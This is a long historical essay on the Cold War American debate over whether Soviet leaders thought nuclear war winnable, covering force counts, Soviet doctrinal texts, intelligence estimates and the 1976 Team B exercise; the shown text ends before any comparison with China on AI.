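# Did Soviet leaders believe nuclear war could be won? The Cold War dispute, the later evidence, and the comparison with Beijing on AI

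## What was in dispute and why it mattered

In the 1970s and early 1980s, American officials, intelligence analysts and scholars disagreed about whether Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war with the United States. They drew opposite conclusions from the same Soviet military writings, weapons programmes and public speeches. The most famous episode was Team B, a panel of outside experts who wrote a rival to the official intelligence assessment in 1976, but the disagreement began earlier and continued afterwards. It was hard to settle at the time, partly because evidence about Soviet intentions was thin, partly because asking whether Soviet leaders thought nuclear war winnable combined several different questions, and partly because treaties and weapons budgets depended on the answer. Interviews and archives that became available after 1989 have since settled parts of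 it.

### The balance of forces

The dispute grew out of a change in the number of missiles and bombers with which each superpower could reach the other's homeland. These strategic nuclear forces consisted of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) based mostly in underground silos, ballistic missiles on submarines, and long-range bombers. In 1965 the United States had about four times as many of these as the Soviet Union, but by the mid-1970s it had fewer. The counts below come from *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*, compiled by Norris, Arkin and Cochran for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. "Launchers" here means missile launchers plus bombers.

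| End of year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1,888 | 4,251 | 463 | 829 |
| 1970 | 2,100 | 4,960 | 1,835 | 2,216 |
| 1976 | 2,092 | 10,436 | 2,545 | 3,477 |

The Soviet Union passed the United States in ICBMs in 1970 and in submarine missile launchers in 1974–75, according to the CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976). Over the same years, the American lead in warheads grew from about 2,700 to about 7,000. It grew because the United States began deploying MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets, in 1970, about five years before the Soviet Union did. The Pentagon's public warhead counts were lower, but they also showed a large American lead, with 8,900 warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,500 in mid-1976.

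So who was ahead? It depended on what one measured. The CIA found the Soviet Union leading in launchers, in explosive power and in throw weight, which is the payload its missiles could lift. The United States led in warheads and in the ability to destroy hardened targets such as missile silos. For that last ability the agency used a quantity called the K factor:

K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Y is the warhead's yield in megatons. CEP, the "circular error probable", is the radius in nautical miles within which half the warheads should land. K depends much more on accuracy than on yield. Halving the CEP quadruples K, which would otherwise take eight times the yield. American missiles were more accurate, and their lead in K widened through the first half of the decade. The worry was that the large Soviet missiles, which had room for many more warheads, might threaten the American silos in the future if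 their accuracy improved as well.

Meanwhile the two governments were negotiating. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), signed in May 1972, capped ICBMs at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. As Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported, it put no limit on bombers or on the number of warheads a missile could carry. It therefore roughly froze the number of missiles, in which Moscow had caught up, but not the number of warheads, in which Washington was ahead for the time being. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff called the result "relative" parity, meaning rough equality. Each side feared the other might still be seeking superiority, meaning a lead large enough to be of some use.

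### The vocabulary of nuclear strategy

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it could gain. In January 1965, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara judged that destroying a quarter to a third of a country's population and about two-thirds of its industry would be enough to deter any attacker. The ability to inflict that much damage even after a surprise attack is called assured destruction. When both sides have it, the condition is called mutual assured destruction, and neither can protect itself by attacking first.

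Counterforce means aiming at the enemy's weapons and command posts rather than its cities. It is one form of damage limitation, which covers anything that would reduce a country's own losses in a nuclear war, including air and missile defences and civilian shelters. McNamara also wanted some damage limitation. In the same 1965 statement, he said that American forces could limit damage by hitting enemy bombers and missiles at their bases, if they struck before launch.

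A counterforce strike can't destroy a missile that has already left its silo, so a country that wants to limit damage has a reason to fire early. It must still decide how early. A first strike is an attack begun without waiting for any sign that the enemy is about to attack. Preemption is striking because one believes the enemy is about to launch. Launch under attack is firing after radars and satellites have detected incoming missiles but before they land. A government may also decide to absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever weapons survive.

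American analysts could count silos from photographs and estimate the missiles' accuracy, but they could not tell from either when Soviet commanders meant to fire. The same missile could be used to strike first or to retaliate. The reason for deploying a missile could also be unclear. Looking back in 1976, the CIA offered three possible reasons for the deployment of the SS-9, a very large Soviet ICBM of the late 1960s: to make up for poor accuracy with a bigger explosion, to offset a large American missile, or to gain some counterforce capability. The agency did not know which was right.

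### Four questions inside one

A writer for Time, some time after the death of the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in 1982, described as a single "momentous riddle" whether the Soviets were willing to start a nuclear war and whether they thought they could win it. Those are two questions, and there are at least two more nearby:

1. Did Soviet leaders want a nuclear war?
2. If one came anyway, would they fight for the best outcome they could get?
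3. Did they expect a victory worth having, one that left a functioning state better off than if it had stayed at peace?
4. Would they strike first?

A government can prepare to get the best outcome it can from a nuclear war without believing it could win or intending to strike first. It might dread nuclear war, expect to lose half its cities, and order its forces not to fire until enemy warheads have landed. It could still dig shelters and aim its surviving missiles at the enemy's unused silos and bomber bases, because any weapon destroyed there cannot hit a city later. Its war plans would be full of counterforce targets and its manuals would tell officers how to prevail, so someone who read only those documents could easily conclude that it thought nuclear war was a risk worth taking.

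The United States was not far from this position itself. Donald Rumsfeld, as Secretary of Defense, wrote in the mid-1970s that hitting some enemy silos, airfields and submarine bases "on a second strike should not be ruled out". (The fit is imperfect, since Washington also kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first if it were losing a conventional war in Europe.)

In January 1977, American intelligence agencies came close to separating the questions in an assessment of Soviet strategic objectives, and the points they agreed on answer the first two. George Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, sent out the assessment with a covering note. *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Bush)* says the agencies agreed that Moscow did not aim at war. It wanted to avoid even a direct conventional clash with the United States that might escalate, and it recognised that a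 nuclear attack on the Soviet Union would put everything it had achieved at risk, whatever its military advantages. The agencies also agreed that Soviet military doctrine called for forces able to fight, survive and win a nuclear war.

They split on the third. Some agencies believed that the Soviet leaders saw a war-winning capability as "practical and attainable" and expected to move closer to it over the next ten years. Others believed that the leaders had no realistic expectation of achieving it. Both groups had read the same doctrine, but they disagreed about how much it revealed of what the leaders believed. Military doctrine is a state's official view of what a future war would be like and how to prepare for it. An army has reasons to adopt an optimistic doctrine whatever its political leaders privately think, since few officers train hard for a war they have been told is hopeless.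 Bush conceded in his covering note that there was very little hard evidence on Soviet objectives, and this applies to the points of agreement as much as to the split.

Whether Moscow would strike first is hard to determine, because a leader who would never launch a surprise first strike might still preempt an attack he believed was coming. The peacetime readiness of Soviet forces was an ambiguous clue. In 1976 the CIA believed that the Soviet Union kept only a small fraction of its ICBMs fully ready, had no more than 15 percent of its missile submarines on patrol, and left its bombers exposed on their bases. The United States kept about half its missile submarines at sea and many of its bombers on alert. The CIA inferred that Soviet planners did not expect an attack out of the blue and counted on a period of warning. This made a surprise first strike seem less likely but did not rule out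 preemption, since planners who expected warning might also have intended to act on it.

Ermarth (1978), in *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought*, complained that three schools kept arguing past each other. One held that the Soviets thought as Americans did, whatever they said, a view critics called mirror-imaging. Another held that what the Soviets said did not matter. The third held that they meant what they said and were therefore seeking superiority. Ermarth, a former CIA analyst who had moved to the White House's National Security Council staff, thought Soviet leaders might well believe they could win under favourable conditions, and might equally believe they could lose. But he took it as common ground that elites in both countries regarded an all-out nuclear war as an immense disaster. That combination of beliefs is quite coherent if "winnable" is treated as four questions,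 though it makes little sense if it is treated as one.

### How the government recorded its answer

The official American view appeared in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), each of which gave the US intelligence agencies' agreed judgement on a question. *Intentions and Capabilities* (Steury, 1996) describes how they were produced. Each was issued under the authority of the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and nominally headed all the agencies. From 1950 to 1973, a Board of National Estimates, with a staff close to the CIA and a strong contingent of academics, wrote the drafts from material the agencies sent in. The agencies' representatives then argued over the wording, and a committee of agency heads approved the result. In 1973 the new director, William Colby, replaced the board and its staff with National Intelligence Officers, specialists who each supervised one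 subject and borrowed analysts from across the government to write the drafts.

The most important estimates here have numbers beginning with 11, the code for the Soviet Union. From 1974, the annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces was numbered 11-3/8 and combined an older series on defences (11-3) with one on attack forces (11-8).

An agency that could not accept the text could register a dissent, usually in a footnote under its chief's name or title. The head of Air Force intelligence, for example, might use a footnote to contradict the paragraph above it. Formally, these dissents were as much a part of the estimate as the main text, but the main text nearly always gave the director's view. This made everyone else look like an objector and, Steury notes, gave the CIA a kind of hegemony over the process.

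People within this system had disagreed about Soviet aims since the 1960s. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* recounts that analysts then generally tended to think Moscow wanted across-the-board supremacy, while the Board of National Estimates doubted that the Soviets could realistically hope for it. By 1969 there were so many dissents that a White House staff member told Henry Kissinger, the National Security Advisor, that the year's draft seemed "a strenuous exercise in avoiding meaningful conclusions". The January 1977 assessment set out two lines of argument instead of a single view. It did not identify which agencies held which, because Bush thought that listing their positions would only confuse the reader.

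### What hung on the answer

The prospects for arms control depended on whether Soviet leaders expected a worthwhile victory. If they accepted that neither side could escape destruction, equal limits would serve both governments, and the Soviet build-up was an effort to catch up. Time's *Another Missile Gap* reported that advocates of arms control in the American government took this view and thought Moscow wanted parity so as not to negotiate from weakness. If Soviet leaders were instead seeking a usable lead, they would sign only limits that left room for it. SALT I had left plenty of room by not restricting MIRVs, which, as *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) explains, made possible the large increase in Soviet ICBM warheads that followed. The SALT II agreement of 1979 restricted MIRVs only moderately.

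In 1977 the agencies agreed on points that gave some support to both camps. They agreed that Moscow recognised mutual deterrence as a fact it would find very hard to change, but had never accepted mutual assured destruction as a principle and was unlikely to hold back its own programmes for the sake of stability. If so, a treaty could still work, but Moscow would probably not reciprocate American restraint without one.

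The link to weapons was more direct, as the dispute over the Soviet SS-9 missile had already shown. In 1969 President Nixon wanted Congress to pay for Safeguard, a system of anti-ballistic missiles that would protect some of the American missile force. The case for it was much stronger if the SS-9 carried MIRVs, because the missile might then destroy American silos in a first strike. *Breaking the ONE*, Pulcini's history of the estimates, recounts that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress the missile had MIRVs or soon would. The Board of National Estimates refused to agree, though under pressure it softened its language and included the dissents. Congress approved Safeguard that year. Everyone involved knew that a finding about a Soviet warhead would strengthen or weaken the case for an American programme.

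By the mid-1970s the list of programmes had grown to include the B-1 bomber, the Trident submarine and its missiles, long-range cruise missiles, and the M-X, a large new ICBM. Someone who thought Soviet leaders expected to win a nuclear war would want weapons that could destroy Soviet silos and command posts, to undermine that expectation. Someone who thought they expected only ruin would be content with submarines that could survive an attack, and might regard the M-X as harmful, because a missile able to destroy Soviet silos gives Soviet commanders a reason to fire theirs early. Ermarth wrote that the United States had held back from acquiring a serious ability to destroy silos for roughly this reason.

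This made the argument about Moscow's beliefs partly an argument about what Washington should buy. The military services and the agencies that worked for them had money at stake. That gave people on both sides a reason to prefer one reading before they had looked at the evidence, though it did not make either side wrong. Soviet analysts had their own problem with evidence. In 1977, some American agencies believed that Moscow was concluding from the B-1, Trident, the M-X and the cruise missiles that the United States was thinking about superiority.

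## What Soviet leaders and officers wrote about nuclear war, 1953 to 1976

Soviet leaders and officers wrote a great deal about nuclear war between Stalin's death in 1953 and the Team B exercise of 1976. The most famous text, Sokolovsky's *Military Strategy*, was a textbook for officers. Others were speeches by heads of government, magazine articles, or papers in a journal that only officers could read. Each side in the American dispute could find quotations that supported its view, so interpreting the quotations depended heavily on who had written each text, for whom, and with what authority.

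| Date | Author and text | Audience | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1954 | Malenkov, election speech | Soviet voters | Head of government, but the Party disowned the key sentence in 1955 |
| February 1956 | Khrushchev, Twentieth Party Congress | Communist Party | Party line |
| January 1960 | Khrushchev, speech to the Supreme Soviet | Parliament and public | Basis of official military doctrine |
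| 1960, 1965 | Talensky, articles in *International Affairs* | Readers interested in foreign policy | A general's own opinion |
| October 1961 | Malinovsky, Twenty-second Party Congress | Communist Party | Defence minister setting out doctrine |
| 1962, 1963, 1968 | Sokolovsky and others, *Military Strategy* | Officers, and readers abroad | Textbook on carrying out doctrine |
| 1965 | Rybkin, article in *Communist of the Armed Forces* | Officers | Military journal |
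| 1960s and 1970s | Various officers, *Military Thought* | Officers only | Restricted General Staff journal |
| 1974 | Brezhnev, public statement | Soviet and foreign public | Party leader |

### Malenkov's warning and his retreat

Georgy Malenkov, who became head of the Soviet government after Stalin died, told voters on 12 March 1954 that a third world war "would mean the destruction of world civilization", in the translation given in Time's *The Cold War*. Time remarked that this was new to Russians, whose leaders, including Malenkov, had told them for years that a new war would destroy only the capitalist world.

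Malenkov retreated that spring. He told one chamber of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, only that an aggressor who resorted to atomic weapons "would be crushed", Time reported. In the other chamber, Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Communist Party, said that such a war would end in the collapse of capitalism.

Despite his retreat, the Party's Central Committee decided to remove him at a closed session on 31 January 1955. The Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955), a translated record from an American research institute, records the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, calling the remark "a very dangerous theoretical error". Molotov argued that communists existed to overthrow capitalism and that Marx had predicted communism would triumph. In his view, anyone who thought that war would destroy civilisation along with capitalism had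 stopped reasoning like a communist. He complained that even Palmiro Togliatti, the leader of the Italian communists, was now repeating the phrase.

Khrushchev's objection was more practical. On 8 February he told the Party's members in the Supreme Soviet that the phrase could only "demobilize people", according to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955). In its decree, the Central Committee likewise argued that people who expected the end of the world would stop struggling against the imperialists, who were counting on atomic blackmail.

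Both meetings were closed, so neither man was speaking to impress Washington. They explained Malenkov's error by appealing to theory and morale, not to any estimate of the damage, so their remarks don't show that they had worked out how the Soviet Union would survive. Malenkov's rivals also had many other grounds for attacking him. The decree charged him with closeness to Lavrenti Beria, the executed secret police chief, with failures in agriculture, and with having been ready to give up East Germany. He protested that his colleagues had looked at the speech before he gave it. The affair is weak evidence of what Soviet leaders believed about nuclear war, though it is much better evidence of what a Soviet official could safely say about it.

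### Khrushchev in public and in private

Khrushchev soon revised the theory himself, though more carefully. Soviet leaders had held that war with the capitalist states was inevitable, and at the Twentieth Party Congress in February 1956 he declared that it was not. He kept the rest of the old position. The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View*, a 1980 survey, described the resulting view that war need not come, but that if it did, it would destroy capitalism and the survivors would build socialism. Most of the military texts that followed are also conditional, beginning with some version of "if the imperialists unleash it".

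Khrushchev's speech to the Supreme Soviet on 14 January 1960 became the founding text of the decade's military doctrine. *Soviet Military Doctrine* (Scott, 1971), a text-by-text study for the US Army, found that later writers returned to the speech even after Khrushchev's fall. Khrushchev said that a war would begin with strikes deep inside each country, and that no capital or large industrial centre would escape attack in the first minutes. He said a surprise attack could not win the war, because the Soviet Union had duplicated its rockets and enough would survive to hit back. He predicted that the Soviet Union would survive despite great losses, while the West would suffer more and capitalism would end. He proposed to cut the army because, he argued, firepower now mattered more than the number of troops.

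The point about duplicated rockets is the reasoning behind assured destruction, though Khrushchev did not use the term. Yet in the same speech he promised that socialism would outlive the war. That promise deserves some suspicion, because he was trying to win support for troop cuts in a country that had just been told to rely on rockets. Scott also notes that most American readers knew several of Khrushchev's claims about the balance of forces were inaccurate. If he exaggerated Soviet strength, he may well have exaggerated the chances of survival too.

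Khrushchev gave the Soviet armed forces a doctrine of victory, but records of his private conversations and of the leadership's meetings indicate that he thought nuclear war too dangerous to wage. Historians could read these records only decades later. His belief had little effect on military doctrine, or even on his foreign policy, which was full of threats. But when war became a real possibility, over Berlin and then over Cuba in October 1962, he looked for a way out. We can't infer from his view what his marshals thought, or what his successors thought after they removed him in October 1964.

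### Why officers had to promise victory

Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, set out the new doctrine in more detail at the Party Congress of October 1961. He said a world war would kill hundreds of millions of people and turn whole countries into "lifeless deserts covered with ashes". He also said he was deeply convinced the socialist camp would win it.

Soviet writers' definition of doctrine, which included the state's attitude to war as well as its view of how to fight one, helps to explain how he could say both. In a 1962 pamphlet Malinovsky divided doctrine into "two sides: political and military-technical". The Party leadership decided the political side, which ranked higher and covered whether and why the Soviet Union would fight. The Soviet position on these questions was that war was avoidable and that only the imperialists would start one. The military-technical side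 covered weapons, training and methods of fighting once a war had begun. Officers mostly wrote about this side.

Soviet doctrine could therefore be peaceful on its political side and offensive on its military-technical side. Four officers wrote in *On Soviet Military Science* (1964) that the doctrine "bears an offensive character" and also that the Soviet Union planned to attack nobody. They meant that if attacked it would fight as offensively as it could. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the USSR's "Defensive" Doctrine*, a Soviet book of 1987 still used this distinction to reconcile a "defensive" doctrine with a textbook that stressed strategic offensives, saying that only the political side was defensive. The article criticizes this argument because Moscow had described even the invasions of Finland, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan as defensive. It is fair to doubt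 that a peaceful political side shows peaceful intentions, but by the same reasoning an offensive military-technical side is poor evidence of a plan to start a war.

Officers had little choice about what to write on victory. Party theory held that history would end in socialism, and the Central Committee had dismissed a head of government partly for suggesting that it might not. The four officers wrote in 1964 that the principles of doctrine "have the force of law" for military personnel. Officers also had to consider morale, and The Christian Science Monitor reported that American doves discounted the confidence expressed in the operational manuals for that reason.

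None of this shows that officers disbelieved what they wrote. A sincere officer and an obedient one would have written the same sentence, so the sentence alone is weak evidence of what either believed.

### One passage on victory, read two ways

A group of officers under Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, a former Chief of the General Staff, wrote *Military Strategy*, which first appeared in 1962. The CIA's *Some Observations on the Revised Edition of "Military Strategy"* (1963) noted that it was the first comprehensive Soviet work on strategy in 36 years. The book described strategy as subordinate to doctrine and responsible for working out how to carry doctrine out. The third edition, published in 1968 in a series called the Officer's Library, had a print run of 30,000 and was meant for officers to study on their own.

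*Soviet military strategy* was also written with foreign readers in mind. The foreword to the 1963 edition quoted Malinovsky's view that the best defence is to warn the enemy of one's strength, and gave this as the reason for not hiding the book's ideas about a future war. A book about winning was thus also meant to help deter. In *A postscript on the significance of the book "Soviet military strategy"*, Wolfe (1963) drew on his work as one of its translators at RAND, an American research institute. He thought the book was meant mainly to inform Soviet readers and also to serve as propaganda, and he saw in it an unstable compromise between contending views.

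The revisions support his view to some extent. Goure, also of RAND, found about fifty pages of new material in the second edition. The 1962 edition said that an attack on any socialist country would "inevitably" become a world war. The 1963 edition said that it "might", a change that doves could quote. Hawks could quote a new statement that the Soviet Union needed military-technical superiority, in quantity and quality, over a probable aggressor.

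*Military Strategy* (1962) said in its chapter on the nature of modern war that a new world war would "naturally end in victory" for the communist system over a capitalist one that was "historically doomed to destruction". It said the balance of political, economic and military forces guaranteed this outcome, but that victory "will not come by itself" and the country had to prepare for it thoroughly.

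One can read this as a plan. The chapter moves straight from history to preparation, and the rest of it lists what victory would take: massed strikes on the enemy's nuclear weapons and on his military, political and economic centres, superiority in the production of nuclear rockets, and success in the shortest time with the fewest losses. It also calls for frustrating an attack by the "timely infliction" of a shattering blow, which could well mean preemption. The Soviet Union went on to acquire much of what the doctrine required. Scott, who considered whether the writings might be disinformation, pointed out that the texts of the early 1960s had called for weapons such as the SS-9, anti-missile defences and nuclear submarines, all of which later appeared. On this reading, the Soviet leadership thought victory possible and was paying for the weapons to achieve it.

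One can also read it as a ritual statement followed by ordinary military advice. On this reading, capitalism loses in the first sentence because Soviet doctrine held that history had doomed it, with or without a war. After 1955 no officer could have published the opposite view. Any army tells its officers to prepare, and the instruction also suited marshals who wanted large forces of every kind while Khrushchev was trying to cut them. The same writers called the coming war unprecedentedly destructive, but they did not say how many Soviet cities would survive, or how many would have to survive for the result to count as a victory.

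The passage shows that Soviet planners meant to fight for the best outcome available. It can't show that anyone expected a victory worth having, because it gives no estimate of the losses. Reading it as a plan better explains the weapons, while reading it as ritual explains the odd confidence of the first sentence. Both readings can be true, since a committee wrote the book.

### The argument over whether nuclear war could serve policy

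In 1960, Major General Nikolai Talensky of the General Staff came close to denying that a nuclear war could be won. He wrote in *International Affairs*, a Moscow monthly, that there was no practical way to repulse a nuclear rocket attack, that at least 500 to 600 million people would die, and that starting such a war would be suicide for the aggressor. He concluded that war as an instrument of policy "is becoming outdated", in *Time* magazine's translation.

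Talensky's doubts touched a sensitive point of theory, because Lenin had adopted the Prussian strategist Clausewitz's idea that war is a continuation of politics. The idea can mean that wars grow out of political conflicts, which would be as true of a nuclear war as of any other. It can also mean that war is a useful way of getting what one wants, which Talensky doubted. A critic could defend the first meaning without accepting the second, though Western readers did not always notice the difference. Sokolovsky's group held to the orthodox formula, writing in the 1968 edition that the essence of war as a continuation of politics did not change with technology. They blamed "military ideologists of imperialism" for suggesting otherwise.

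Talensky returned to the subject in the spring of 1965. Colonel E. Rybkin answered for the orthodox side later that year with an article on the "essence" of nuclear war in *Communist of the Armed Forces*. *Shifts in Soviet Views on the Proper Focus of Military Development* (McConnell, 1985) records that the "tougher-minded" Colonel I. Grudinin attacked Rybkin for a concession in the article, writing in the army newspaper *Red Star* in July 1966. The newspaper ran an editorial on the essence of war as late as January 1967.

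McConnell also noticed that the second edition of General K. Bochkarev's book omitted his 1963 warning that thermonuclear war would threaten "the very existence of mankind". Bochkarev still held this view in June 1965. The new edition was in galleys that August and went to press in December. The timing, in the middle of the quarrel over Talensky, makes it more likely that someone had told officers to stop writing this way than that Bochkarev had changed his mind.

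If so, the order did not reach everyone. In a Soviet article that RAND (1968) translated, humanity faced a choice between peaceful development and a thermonuclear war "threatening the very foundations of civilization". Malenkov had lost his job partly for expressing a similar view.

### Military Thought and other restricted writing

Western analysts valued the General Staff's journal *Military Thought* (*Voennaya mysl'*) because the Soviet authorities kept it confidential, and officers writing for one another had no obvious reason to frighten or reassure Washington. Its articles covered subjects from the economics of doctrine to the defence of sea routes. In October 1968, Sokolovsky and one of his co-authors wrote there on the problems of strategy.

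The journal's secrecy removed one motive for distortion but left the others. Its contributors had often written the open books too. Bochkarev, for instance, published in the journal in 1968, after dropping his warning. They answered to the same Party and had the same interest in larger forces. They also wrote mostly about how to fight, so even a candid article might reveal nothing about whether the political leaders thought fighting worthwhile.

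Restricted texts were sometimes less alarming than public ones. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, compared two versions of a Soviet textbook on tactics, both published in 1966 and edited by the same general. The open version dealt mainly with nuclear combat, while the secret one dealt entirely with conventional combat under the threat of enemy nuclear use. Hines, a former American government analyst who had taken part in the disputes of the 1980s, concluded that the Soviet military had deliberately kept up a public image of readiness to use nuclear weapons while its real thinking was more flexible.

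The open literature shifted slowly in this direction. Scott compared the 1962 and 1965 editions of *Marxism-Leninism on War and the Army*, another officers' text. The later one added that doctrine allowed for a war with conventional weapons. The 1968 edition more cautiously described conventional "operations" that might escalate. A quotation from 1962 was therefore a little out of date by 1968, but some American analysts still used such quotations in the early 1980s as proof of current doctrine, a practice Hines called indefensible.

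### What the politicians said, 1969 to 1974

By the end of the 1960s the political leadership was moving towards Talensky's view. The Christian Science Monitor reported that at the first business meeting of the SALT talks in 1969, the Soviet delegation said war between the two countries would be disastrous for both and "tantamount to suicide" for whoever started it. In 1971 Leonid Brezhnev, who had succeeded Khrushchev as Party leader, stopped calling for the Soviet Union to preserve the superiority of its weapons and spoke of equal security. In 1964 he had said that a nuclear war would end in the complete defeat of capitalism, but by 1974 he was saying that existing stockpiles could destroy everything living on earth several times over.

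American hawks regarded such statements as deception. They had some reason to, since the SALT statement went straight to American negotiators, whom Moscow wanted to persuade. But the Monitor reported that Soviet officers resisted the new line in a debate that ran from 1974 to 1977, which would be odd if everyone understood it to be a ruse. Soviet leaders also disagreed among themselves. Hines later learned that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, had privately preferred to rely on large numbers of missiles and on striking first. Brezhnev went further in public from January 1977, when he explicitly denied seeking superiority.

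### What happened to the words in translation

Russian has two words for deterrence. *Ustrashenie* means frightening someone and suggests coercion, while *sderzhivanie* means restraining or holding back. Hines found that Soviet translators used *ustrashenie* when Americans spoke of their own deterrence and *sderzhivanie* when the policy was Soviet. An American official who tried to reassure Moscow by saying that the United States relied on deterrence would therefore seem, in Russian, to be saying that it relied on intimidation.

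General Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed the Strategic Rocket Forces' research institute, told Hines in 1993 that military experts did not use *sderzhivanie* (deterrence) for Soviet doctrine. They spoke of "not allowing" (*ne dopustit'*). The Soviet Union would not allow American leaders to believe that they could attack without suffering a devastating reply, or to feel so secure that they tried to impose their will in Europe or took risks in the Third World. An American would call most of this deterrence. But someone who searched Soviet military writing for *sderzhivanie* would have found it mainly in descriptions of American policy, and could easily have concluded that the Soviet armed forces lacked the idea.

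Hawks most often called Soviet doctrine "war-fighting", but the term had no Russian original. Some American linguists used it to translate *voina*, which simply means war, and Hines recalls that colleagues who did not read Russian were surprised to learn that the term was not a Soviet one. The translation made a general statement about war sound like a preference for waging it. Still, the lack of a Russian term doesn't prove that Soviet officers had no plan to fight a nuclear war, and those who wrote about destroying enemy missiles were certainly writing about fighting.

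The contrast was sharper still because analysts were comparing writing by Soviet officers with writing largely by American civilians. The Soviet Union published what its generals wrote about war because war was their responsibility. In the United States, most of the public discussion came from political scientists and lawyers, who wrote about preventing war, while the officers who drew up the nuclear war plans worked in secret.

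## The Team B exercise of 1976

The Team B exercise began with a complaint about missile accuracy and submarine-hunting, and only later expanded to Soviet doctrine. The complaint came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of scientists, businessmen and retired officials who reviewed the intelligence agencies' work for the White House. The board had some grounds for thinking that the annual estimates of Soviet strategic forces were too low. In 1964 the estimators did not believe that the Soviet Union was trying to match the United States in long-range missiles and bombers, but six years later it had more ICBMs than the United States.

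### The Board's complaint and Colby's reply

Henry Kissinger encouraged the Board at first. *Talker for Lunch with PFIAB* (Ober, 1975), a briefing note for Kissinger, records that he suggested in June 1975 that its members send President Ford their views on the strategic estimates. The Board's chairman, George W. Anderson Jr, did so on 8 August (Anderson, 1975, *Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr*). The Board considered the 1974 estimate seriously misleading and complained of "a sense of complacency unsupported by the facts". Kissinger told Ford that same morning that the Board was "overdoing the strategic estimate a bit", though he agreed that the estimates could improve, according to the Office of the Historian's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*. White House staff developed the Board's proposal into an experiment in which an independent group, partly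 from outside the government, would make its own estimate of the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs and of Soviet progress in hunting submarines.

William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, replied in November with the unanimous backing of the agency heads. Colby (1975), in *Possible Revisions in the NIE Process*, denied that the 1974 estimate was complacent. It had described Soviet forces as steadily improving and had concluded that Moscow was unlikely, within ten years, to have weapons that could prevent devastating American retaliation. He found it hard to see how an improvised group could do better than agencies that already consulted outside experts. Such a group could produce sharply drawn scenarios, he wrote, but intelligence officers owed their readers both a warning of what the Soviets might do and a judgement of how likely they were to do it. He asked the Board to read the 1975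 estimate before going further.

This only delayed the proposal. On 4 December officials gave the Board a 90-minute presentation, CIA's *Briefing on NIE 11-3/8-75* (1975), and reserved half the time for the Board's proposals. Three Board members, including the physicist Edward Teller, then found weaknesses in the 1975 estimate as well, and the Board asked again in April 1976.

In May the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending. As Donald Rumsfeld told Ford, this meant that the same weapons had cost more than the agency thought, not that the Soviets had more of them. But the revision made the agency's record harder to defend that month.

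### Bush's terms

George Bush, who had replaced Colby, agreed to the experiment. When the official in charge of the estimates asked permission to send the Board a draft of the rules, Bush wrote "let her fly!!" on the note. Cherne, who had succeeded Anderson, set out twelve rules in *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*. The agencies' own analysts, the "A Team", would write that year's estimate as usual. A "B Team" would separately study the same evidence on each of three issues. The two sides would then exchange drafts, meet, revise, and criticise each other in writing. Cherne twice ruled out seeking compromise. The meetings were meant to make each side defend its use of evidence in front of well-informed peers.

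Two of the panels examined technical subjects: the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs and Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", examined Soviet strategic objectives, a subject that had not been in the 1975 plan. Adding it changed the character of the exercise, because nobody had a way to measure what the Soviet leadership wanted. Evidence on the technical subjects was patchy too (the accuracy panel had no data on the guidance systems of two of the newest Soviet missiles), but better data could in principle settle an argument about guidance.

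### The members and their brief

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the objectives panel. His four associates were William Van Cleave, a professor; Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency; John Vogt, a retired Air Force general; and Thomas Wolfe of RAND, who had helped translate Sokolovsky's book. The panel's five advisers were the former arms negotiator Paul Nitze, the ambassadors Foy Kohler and Seymour Weiss, Major General Jasper Welch of the Air Force, and Paul Wolfowitz of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Fritz Ermarth was one of the experts who briefed them. He later complained that the schools of thought on Soviet strategy were not answering each other's arguments.

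Cherne's rules called for expert knowledge and did not mention opinions. According to the introduction to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), however, members were "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. They had twelve weeks, some had less, and most could work only a few days a week. They admitted that the time was too short and that the product had flaws.

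CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), the minutes of the 18 August meeting, records that the members agreed at once to produce a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the existing estimates rested on unwarranted assumptions, including that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. Several members had worked with the estimates for years, so these judgments were less premature than they look, although the team's library of documents would not be complete until the following Monday. A week later Pipes told them that if they reached a different interpretation, they should make as strong a case for it as possible.

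A lawyer's brief can be useful. It presents one side's best case and leaves the other side to respond and the judge to decide. But it doesn't cover the second duty Colby had described, because an advocate doesn't tell the court how likely his client is to be wrong.

### From counting silos to a belief in victory

Team B began with how the United States collected intelligence. Satellites photographed silos and listening posts picked up signals from missile tests, so analysts had excellent information about Soviet weapons. Human sources were scarce, and analysts suspected them of spreading disinformation. As a result, the panel argued, the agencies had spent more effort studying each individual Soviet ICBM than studying why Moscow was building such a force. *Watching the Bear*, a history published by the CIA, largely supports this, finding that nearly all collection and analysis went to capabilities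 and that judgements about intentions were often only assumptions.

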